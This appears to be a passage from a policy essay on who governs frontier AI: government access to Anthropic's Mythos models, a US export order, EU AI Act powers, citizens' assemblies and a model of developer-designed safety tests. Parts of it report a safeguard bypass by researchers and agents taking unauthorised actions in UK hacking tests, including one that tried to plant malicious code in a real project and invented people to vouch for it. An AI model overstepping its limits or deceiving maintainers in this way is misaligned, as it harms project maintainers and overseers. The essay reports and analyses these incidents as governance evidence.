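News reports used "access" to describe many different requests. A bank that wants access for cyber defence wants to use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software. This gives the bank no influence over the model, just as Cisco gained none over GPT-6 Cyber. A regulator that wants access for oversight needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and whether the developer has met its obligations.

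India's request was mainly about defence. Techlusive (2026) reported that by late April the Indian government was seeking "equitable access" for the country's companies, especially in banking, telecommunications and power, and was discussing this with American officials. Those officials worried that wider access would increase misuse and might leave the US government with too little computing capacity. Japan seems to have done better. According to Semafor, three Japanese banks reportedly received access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Both countries apparently went through the US government, although a private company owned the model.

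The EU wanted both kinds of access and often discussed them together. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for AI hacking tools, and asked that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to Mythos. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, offered the Commission the company's latest model so that Europe's institutions and utilities could be "properly defended".

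Companies that lack access to Mythos can defend themselves fairly well with a competitor's model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their own software, and that going without Mythos was no "doomsday". But regulators can't rely on a competitor's model for oversight, because they would learn almost nothing about Anthropic's safeguards from testing an OpenAI model.

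At the end of May Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected Mythos users. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, participants may use the model only for defensive purposes, so ENISA would have joined on much the same terms as a bank or a software company. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act against frontier developers. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, had told the Parliament in May that the office's own talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

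The two kinds of access overlap in practice. Techzine reports that Glasswing participants may share their findings with regulators, and ENISA's staff would have learned something about the model's abilities by using it. But the two sides first had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. They were still negotiating this after the offer became public, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

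### The American order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the UK institute, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards.

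At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order restricting access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A law firm's article in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

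The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as worded, would have covered the British officials who had just helped test the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the test with other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. It concluded that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new.

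Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already argued, on the day of the order, that no developer can make a model impossible to trick. If one narrow trick were enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, it said, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. The argument is strong if the trick was as minor as Anthropic claimed. But the government did not publish its evidence, and the report that US government testers found Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic. An official in Delhi or Brussels could not have told from this whether Washington had overreacted.

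Critics of wider voting rights worry that governments would vote on systems they do not understand. In this case, the government with the strongest right to decide used it without explaining its decision and, if Anthropic is correct, after misjudging the evidence.

### What Washington got in return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

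By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' trick in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, warn it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department can restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News.

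The US government might have got some of this without the order, because it had worked with Anthropic on testing for nearly two years. But the order led to a change to the model within three weeks, while the EU had spent months just asking to see a model.

Foreign governments did not regain their earlier position when the controls ended. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, and said it was still working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. On 1 July the Commission said the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). Two weeks later Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said at a hearing with Anthropic that the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected it" (White,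 *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

Washington's motives are hard to separate. A Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic had sued (News Ghana, *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*).

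An Indian commentary in Business Standard considered whether the order was partly an attempt to coerce the company. It noted that most trade restrictions that governments had justified on security grounds in recent years were really protectionist. But the commentary thought it was too soon to say the same of AI, because China was considering limits on its best models even though it had gained influence by spreading cheap ones. This seems fair. Lutnick could have settled the matter most simply by giving his reasons, at least to allied governments.

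In its June statement, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bengio and Schaake could probably accept that wording, which leaves open whether any government other than the American one would have a part in the process.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August, come mainly from three articles of the AI Act.

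Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

Article 92, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can check whether the developer has complied with the Act if an Article 91 request did not produce enough information. It can also investigate risks that are serious for the EU as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* quotes the requirement that the request state its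 legal basis and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

Article 93, "Power to request measures", allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

TNW attributed the power to examine models to Article 55, but that article sets out duties for developers, and a developer's duty to assess its own model does not give officials access to it.

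These powers are much stronger than anything Britain has, and broader than they may need to be. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect weights and the computers that host them. Commission staff could inspect both on the developer's premises without taking a copy. But American officials would have a better security argument for refusing access to weights than for refusing API access.

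The powers also depend on Washington more than the text suggests. If Lutnick's licence requirement had still applied in August and the Commission had asked for Mythos 5 under Article 92, Anthropic might have had to choose between a European fine and American penalties. It could have applied for a licence, but then the Commerce Department would have decided whether the EU could enforce its own law.

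### What London and Brussels could see in September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than three months after its offer. TNW points out that the agency had received OpenAI's Astra within about a week of its release.

My best guess is that the approaching start of the Commission's new legal powers helped ENISA get access to the model, though TNW notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference. The Commission had said in May that it would make sure it got access, if needed, once those powers began in August, and ENISA was testing the model five weeks after they did. But Anthropic had made its offer before August, and American restrictions caused part of the delay. OpenAI had also offered access in May, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to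 provide it.

The law's effect is also uncertain because by September ENISA was no longer testing the latest model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA would not have access to it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Only selected American organisations could use it. The Commission may have had a legal argument for more access. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is generally available, so the Commission could claim that the model is already on the European market under another name. Anthropic could reply that the version with fewer safeguards has not been placed on that market.

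Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release either. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the UK's testing institute out of its pre-release tests. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic.

A month earlier, the institute had published a report about the previous model. AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of which involved Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched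 off the developer's safeguards, so the tests did not represent normal use.

Anthropic accepted that its models' behaviour and its security controls had both contributed. It paused some external hacking tests and tightened its monitoring. That pause might explain why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1, as might Anthropic's promise to work with Washington on how it releases new models. Neither explanation has been confirmed, and the second fits poorly with Anthropic's earlier decision to let the institute test Mythos 5 even though most foreigners could not use it.

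The British institute's absence mattered because Anthropic claimed to have reduced the problem the institute had found. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute would have been well placed to check that result while Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

They kept some contact with the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined the nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions, and the institute published an independent report alongside it. The two reports helped people understand an earlier model but came too late to influence the release of the new one.

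### What each government gained

| Government | What it could see | What it could decide | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5's safeguards, but not Mythos 5.1 before release | How to protect its own systems and what to publish; nothing about release | Ministers got independent results; Anthropic tightened its controls after the August report |
| European Union | Very little until September, then Mythos 5 | From 2 August, whether to demand information and access or seek restrictions in the EU | ENISA began testing; no known change to a model |
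| India | No Indian company was on the initial access list | Nothing about Mythos | No reported change by the end of April |
| Japan | Three banks reportedly received access | Nothing about Mythos | The banks could look for flaws in their own systems |
| United States | Early versions, test results and the Amazon report | Whether anyone abroad could use the models | Two models went offline; Anthropic added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation |

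Britain knew a great deal about the models, but this gave it no power over their release and no guarantee of seeing the next one. The US government could stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers, and it came out of the dispute with a promise of more information. This suggests that it is easier for a government to turn power over a developer into knowledge of its models than the reverse. But this is only one case, and Anthropic, as an American company, would have had many reasons to cooperate with the US government anyway.

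The case also provides little evidence of how a foreign vote or veto would work, since nobody had one. A government that wanted to block a release, and not just test or use a model, would probably meet more resistance because the developer would have to give up sales. Other companies may not behave as Anthropic did, since OpenAI handed over Astra more quickly. Several accounts of the negotiations also rely on unnamed officials. A formal Article 92 request for a model that Washington did not want to share would be a much better test of the EU's powers.

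## What can members of the public decide without technical secrets?

Officials and company executives settled the dispute over Mythos without direct public involvement. Many would think this was right, since few people can judge how dangerous an exploit is. The political scientist Robert Dahl answered a similar argument about nuclear weapons in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*.

### Dahl's case against guardians

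In his lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) calls rule by a qualified few "guardianship". Plato wanted philosophers to rule, Confucius held a similar view, and Leninists claimed the right to rule for a party that understood the laws of history. Guardians need knowledge and what Dahl calls virtue, the will to pursue the public good. He admits that nuclear weapons are probably the best case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and none could affect more people. Its supporters claim only that the scientists and officers in charge are good enough, or that a country could train better ones. Frontier AI may be an even better case, since some of the knowledge is dangerous to share.

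Dahl replies that these decisions are partly moral. Someone has to decide whether to fire back after an enemy has destroyed American cities, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. He sees no reason to think that people who plan nuclear strikes are better than others at these questions, and suspects that their work may dull their moral sense.

Dahl also argues that expertise can't settle a choice between risks. One strategy might offer a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if it failed, almost all Americans would die. Another might make war more likely, but the war would kill only about a quarter of them. Dahl gives no probabilities, but if the chance of war were 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, the expected death toll would be about a tenth of the population under either. An expert can calculate that,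 but the calculation doesn't settle whether a small chance of losing almost everyone is better than a larger chance of losing a quarter.

The experts had also made some ordinary mistakes. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply. The United States had also put several warheads on each missile. Many critics had predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder.

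These arguments show that experts have no special authority over values, but not that the public would choose better. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the same choice in different words, most people switched. Experts were no more consistent than anyone else, but this doesn't show that the public would choose well. Dahl adds that power corrupts, that people need some power to protect their own interests, and that a democracy can learn from its mistakes. The last point is weaker for AI if some mistakes are irreversible.

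Dahl accepted delegating decisions to experts, provided the public could take the authority back. Many people seem to want something like this. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards.

Dahl's alternative was a panel of ordinary citizens with time to study the issue. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) traces this idea to a book he published in 1970 and quotes a fuller version from 1989. In that version, about a thousand people, chosen at random, would spend perhaps a year on one issue and then announce their choices. They could meet remotely, hold hearings and commission research, with scholars to advise them. A separate panel would decide which issues to take up. In another sketch, quoted in *Dahl’s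 arguments against an allotted legislature* (2010), members would keep their usual pay and could question an elected official.

### Judgements of value and questions of fact

Members of such a panel would need facts from specialists, but could make the value judgements themselves.

| Decision | What the public can judge | What it has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model with hacking skills | How much harm to accept in return for safer software | How often the safeguards fail, and what attackers can already do |
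| Who should bear the risk | Whether small hospitals should face more danger so that large banks can face less | Which organisations can install fixes quickly |
| How long to wait | Whether a few months of extra safety are worth a few months of lost benefits | What testers could learn in that time, and what rival developers would do |
| Who should pay for mistakes | Whether the loss should fall on the developer, the user or the victim | How large the damage could be, and whether investigators could trace its cause |

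Values are harder to separate from facts when people set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a panel decides that nobody may run a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone. In a world of about eight billion people, a risk at that limit amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, or about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment suggests that people might accept one of these three descriptions of the same risk and reject another. The panel should probably see all three before it decides.

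Someone would then have to estimate the risk for an actual model, which the UN's scientific panel declined to do even for AI in general. If one group of specialists said 1 in 100 and another said 1 in a million, the limit alone would not settle whether the developer could proceed. The citizens would need a rule for disagreement, such as making the developer wait until its independent testers agree. Choosing that rule is a value judgement about which error is worse, but the rule's consequences depend on facts, including how long the testers would take, what patients would lose if a new medicine were delayed, and whether a less careful company would go ahead in the meantime.

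Specialists also make value judgements when they report facts. A tester who calls a risk "severe" has decided how much evidence is enough to raise the alarm. Citizens therefore need to be able to call witnesses back and ask about their choice of words, even after the discussion has moved from facts to values.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, recommends three tasks for an assembly: deciding how much risk society should bear, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, citizens could have judged, without learning how the agents got in, whether OpenAI was right to continue its tests after May. Citizens are poorly placed to diagnose a technical fault. The post points out that diagnosis has to happen fast, takes specialised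 knowledge and may involve hazardous information.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, selected at random to resemble the wider population, who study an issue and make recommendations. Organisers usually send out many invitations and draw the members by lot from those who accept. The members read a briefing, hear and question experts, and talk in small groups, then draft recommendations and vote on them. Whoever commissioned the assembly is supposed to respond. In a deliberative poll, participants instead answer the same questionnaire before and after their discussions, so researchers can see how their opinions change. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed this method and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

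The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025, which it describes in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of those 177 by lot, adjusting each person's chance of selection to balance the group by age, sex, education and politics.

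The assembly's members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. Over the four days they chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and support for people changing careers. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems could make decisions on their own. They did not need to see model weights or exploits to reach these conclusions, although a regulator would still have to work out how much autonomy was too much. Universities had organised the assembly, so the Swiss government did not have to follow the proposals or even respond to them.

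A parliament could give an assembly more standing. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee's vice chair urged the government to act on it. In Britain, a report from the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* project recommends a permanent assembly.

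### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, AI companies began asking the public about their models' behaviour. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles and found it less biased in some areas than one trained on principles from its own staff. The company later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and Claude itself, and without public participation.

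OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these. Participants discussed a question online, and software found points on which people with different views agreed. GPT-4 turned these points into draft rules, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, complains that OpenAI never built anything close to what its reach would allow.

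In 2025 OpenAI changed some of its rules after consulting the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who each reviewed between five and 20 chatbot requests. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience.

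Researchers and a model then drafted changes to the rulebook, and OpenAI reviewed them internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The more basic a rule was, the less likely OpenAI was to change it. The reviewers considered dangers that the participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a looser rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. This concern is reasonable, but it isn't a technical secret, so OpenAI could have explained it to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with them.

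Participants in a 2025 forum on AI agents had more chance to discuss the issues. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum, which was held online in November with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies and brought together 503 people in the United States and India. Non-profits and academics checked the briefing for balance, and participants could question experts. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but became more open to them if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess. Executives welcomed the results, but the lab's account doesn't mention any company promising to follow them.

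Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a poll the same lab held a month earlier. In it, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and housing. The state had passed the law the previous year, and the poll gave participants no formal power to amend it.

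None of these exercises went beyond consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Their organisers asked participants only how AI should behave or what policies should govern it, not whether a developer should release a particular frontier model.

### Who sets the question, and who turns up?

The organisers of an assembly can influence its result without misleading anyone, through the questions they ask and the speakers they choose. If they ask how AI agents should behave, participants have little chance to say that a company should not build such agents. One of the Swiss proposals was long-term funding for research, and the organisers were research institutions. There is no sign that they steered the members towards it, but a sceptic would want to know who gave the talks.

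An early assembly can also misjudge which problems are urgent. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a forum post, compares an early global assembly on AI to a climate assembly in the early 1970s. Members of that climate assembly might have decided that air pollution was urgent and that climate change could wait, and politicians could have quoted them for decades. Permanent assemblies could help, because later members can revise earlier conclusions. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen already have permanent assemblies.

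Random invitations do not guarantee a representative group, because people decide whether to accept. Among the Swiss who answered the questionnaire, 11.2% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 6.8% of those willing to attend and 8.1% of the final 40. The draw for the final 40 corrected some of this imbalance, but it could not correct for any differences between the people who replied and the roughly 90% who never did.

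Forty people is also a small sample, although Spada and Peixoto found that it is the median size of such panels in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If 60% of the public support a policy, the share in a random group of 40 will usually be between 45% and 75%, and the group has roughly a one in eight chance of starting without a majority in favour. With Dahl's 1,000 members, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

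The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection, that members who change their minds during an assembly no longer represent the views of people who stayed at home. Fishkin replies that an assembly is meant to find out what people would think if they had time to consider the issue. This is a good answer in principle, but one assembly can't show whether another random group would reach the same conclusion after the same process. To find out, organisers would have to run several assemblies on the same question and compare the results, which would be expensive.

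### Does deliberation change what people think?

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that participants in Meta's forum on AI chatbots changed some of their views substantially after the discussions. People who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let it be offensive. On most questions where the two groups differed, each moved towards the other.

The Colorado study also had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in the state who did not take part in the discussions. Researchers can use these groups to tell whether opinions changed because of the deliberation or because of something in the news. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) made a similar comparison for Meta's forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, and also measured what participants had learned.

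A control group cannot show whether the briefing was fair, because only the participants read it. People may agree more after a discussion because they understand each other better, or because they all read the same slanted document. Researchers could test for slant by giving separate groups briefings written by different people, perhaps one by a developer's staff and one by its critics. If both groups reached similar conclusions, a government could rely on those conclusions with more confidence.

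### Giving the public's answer some force

Members can partly protect themselves against a biased selection of witnesses by choosing some themselves. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a blog post about an earlier Irish convention, warns that amateurs would rely on suggestions from the organisers' staff, lobbyists and the media. Selection may work better if the developer, its critics and the members each name some of the witnesses, and the members can recall any of them. For a frontier model, one witness could be an inspector who has seen the protected evidence and can say whether the public briefing leaves out anything important.

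A duty to answer makes it harder for officials to ignore the results. When Ireland set up that convention in 2012, the government promised to respond in parliament to each recommendation within four months, although it missed the deadline for some later reports. Governments can also promise too much. President Macron told the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected some, and others were weakened before they became law. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. A government should probably promise only what it can deliver, perhaps a written reason for every rejection and a vote in parliament on the most important proposals.

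Some proposals would make the public's decision binding. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by laboratories, researchers and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

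Frazier's plan is attractive because the council could compare constitutions and their likely effects without learning how to build a model. But experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training, so it would need other advisers too. The council would control how models behave, but not whether a company may release them, unless a constitution covered that.

An American council would still leave out most of the people the models affect. *The arsenal and the ballot box*, a paper on nuclear weapons and democracy, makes the same objection to national control of those weapons. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, on how fast AI should advance. They doubt that evaluators who work for a laboratory and judge it by its own risk thresholds could reassure a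 rival company or country.

Landemore's earlier plan for a global AI constitution would start with consultations through chatbots, because they already reach so many people, and end with a global assembly. She accepts that no court could enforce the result, but hopes that governments would face consequences for ignoring it, as they sometimes do when they ignore the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If the assembly had 1,000 members allocated by population, about seven would come from Kenya. That is a much larger share than Kenya would get in MacAskill's international project, but the assembly would only give advice.

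## Is a voice without technical insight only nominal?

A global assembly with seven Kenyan members would have to rely on other people's accounts of any model it discussed, and so would a Kenyan delegate with a binding vote. A critic could therefore say that adding seats changes little. The criticism combines four claims about people who have a say over frontier AI but do not develop it:

1. They cannot check what developers tell them. If a company says that its model is safe, they can only believe it or not.
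2. They cannot frame the options. They can answer a question, but they don't know enough to see that a different question would have been better.
3. They cannot notice what is missing. They have no way to tell a model that never failed a test from one whose failures the developer left out.
4. They cannot build the expertise to improve. People learn to judge frontier models by working on them, so those who start outside tend to stay outside.

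A veto can change an outcome even when its holder is uninformed. But the critic argues that whoever supplies the information largely decides how the holder will use the veto.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members include researchers from Ethiopia, Uganda and Burkina Faso, supports much of this. In its July report, the panel says that most states depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". It adds that countries that cannot test AI risk losing both their influence over standards and their talented people.

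Others have made similar points. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names differences in countries' capacity to govern AI as an obstacle to cooperation. It had a Chinese writing group and contributors from Sri Lanka, Brazil and elsewhere. At the launch of the Panel's report, António Guterres said that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have (UN News, 2026).

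None of them concludes that states without frontier developers should go without a vote. Guterres urged governments to act, and the conference's report calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The conclusion that such states' votes would be merely nominal is a further inference, and it depends on how far each of the four claims holds.

### When the developer designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a biased source of information can achieve without lying. It describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. The numbers in that example also work for a developer and an international board that approves models, but they are only illustrative and don't estimate how many real models are safe.

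Suppose the board gains 1 by approving a safe model, loses 1 by approving an unsafe one, and gets nothing by rejecting either. Each model has a 30% chance of being safe. Without further information, the board would lose 0.4 on average by approving a model, so it rejects every model. It will approve one only if the evidence raises the chance that the model is safe to at least 50%.

The developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe. It can design the test, but it must show the board the design and report the result honestly. If it chose a perfect test, the board would approve 30% of its models. It gets more approvals with a test that passes every safe model and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones.

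Out of 1,000 models, 300 are safe, and all of them pass. Of the 700 unsafe models, 300 also pass. A model that passes therefore has an even chance of being safe, which is just enough for the board to approve it. The board approves 600 models while knowing that 700 of the 1,000 are unsafe. The 300 good approvals and 300 bad ones cancel out, so the board does no better than if it had rejected every model.

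The developer can let at most 300 unsafe models through. With 301, the odds that a passing model is safe would fall slightly below even, and the board would reject every model that passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the board approves when the odds are exactly even, but a cautious developer could let only 299 through to be sure of approval.

Now suppose the board hires an independent tester who is right 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike.

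| What the board learns | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Average gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the developer's test | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Result of the independent test | 270 | 70 | 0.20 |
| The truth about every model | 300 | 0 | 0.30 |

The independent tester wrongly fails 30 safe models that the developer's test would have passed. The board is still much better off, because nobody chose the tester's errors to suit the developer. It gets two-thirds of the value of complete information without receiving any of the models. Controlling the test can therefore matter more than possessing the model, since the board would gain nothing from a copy of the weights if it still relied on the developer's test.

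The board knew how the test worked all along, and that wasn't enough. Hiring an outsider doesn't help either if the company still designs the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking but can limit how precise the studies are. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) adds that a school may help its students find jobs by giving only coarse grades, even if employers understand the policy. A safety certificate that shows only "pass" could help a developer in the same way.

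### How far the example holds

The developer in the example cannot hide a bad result, which is realistic where the law or a public register requires disclosure. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender without such constraints could not gain more from a rational audience, so 60% is the most the developer can expect from a board that understands its incentives.

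A board that doesn't understand the tests can do much worse. Suppose it thinks the results come from the 90% test, but the developer has passed every model. The board approves all 1,000 models and loses 0.40 on each. The claim that outsiders cannot check what developers tell them is most serious here, because they would need to know which test the developer ran.

The example also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A judge may mind convicting an innocent person far more than she values a just verdict. Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion even if her aversion is extreme, provided he does not underestimate it. For a cautious board, though, the independent test may no longer be accurate enough. If an unsafe approval did four times as much harm as a safe one did good, the 70 mistakes would outweigh the 270 successes and the board should go back to rejecting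 everything. For catastrophic risks, a test with 90% accuracy could be nearly useless, and it isn't clear that even the developers have a better one.

Developers may also change what they submit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that if they know how often a test passes bad models, they have a reason to submit many bad or borderline ones. If only 100 of 1,000 submitted models were safe, the independent tester would pass 90 safe models and 90 unsafe ones, and the board's gain would disappear. The board could discourage this by charging for each submission or limiting repeat attempts.

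The developer and the board are also assumed to start with the same belief about the model. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If the board thought only 10% of models were safe, it would reject every model that passed the developer's test, so the developer would have to design a stricter one.

The board could get a similar result by setting a high standard in advance. Suppose it promises to approve only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe. The developer's best test would then pass 300 safe models and about 33 unsafe ones, and the board would gain about 0.27 per model, more than it got from the independent tester. This works only if the developer can design a test that precise and believes that the board will keep its promise. But it suggests that a board can get better information by having a firm power to refuse, much as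 Washington's order to Anthropic ended with a promise of earlier access.

Two other assumptions are harder to relax: that the board asked the right question, and that the developer can't release a model the board refuses. The example divides models into safe and unsafe, but a model might be safe for hospitals in Ohio and unsafe for people who bank by phone in Kenya. A commenter in a forum discussion of the theory, *Bayesian persuasion*, expects that in most cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. If the developer released every model regardless of the board's decision, the board would lose 0.40 on each, even if it knew which ones were safe.

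### Missing options and missing results

The board in the example can only approve or reject. It might prefer to let hospitals use a model a month before everyone else, or to have one dangerous function removed. If the developer writes all the proposals, it can leave these options out, and even a well-informed board would have to choose from a poor list.

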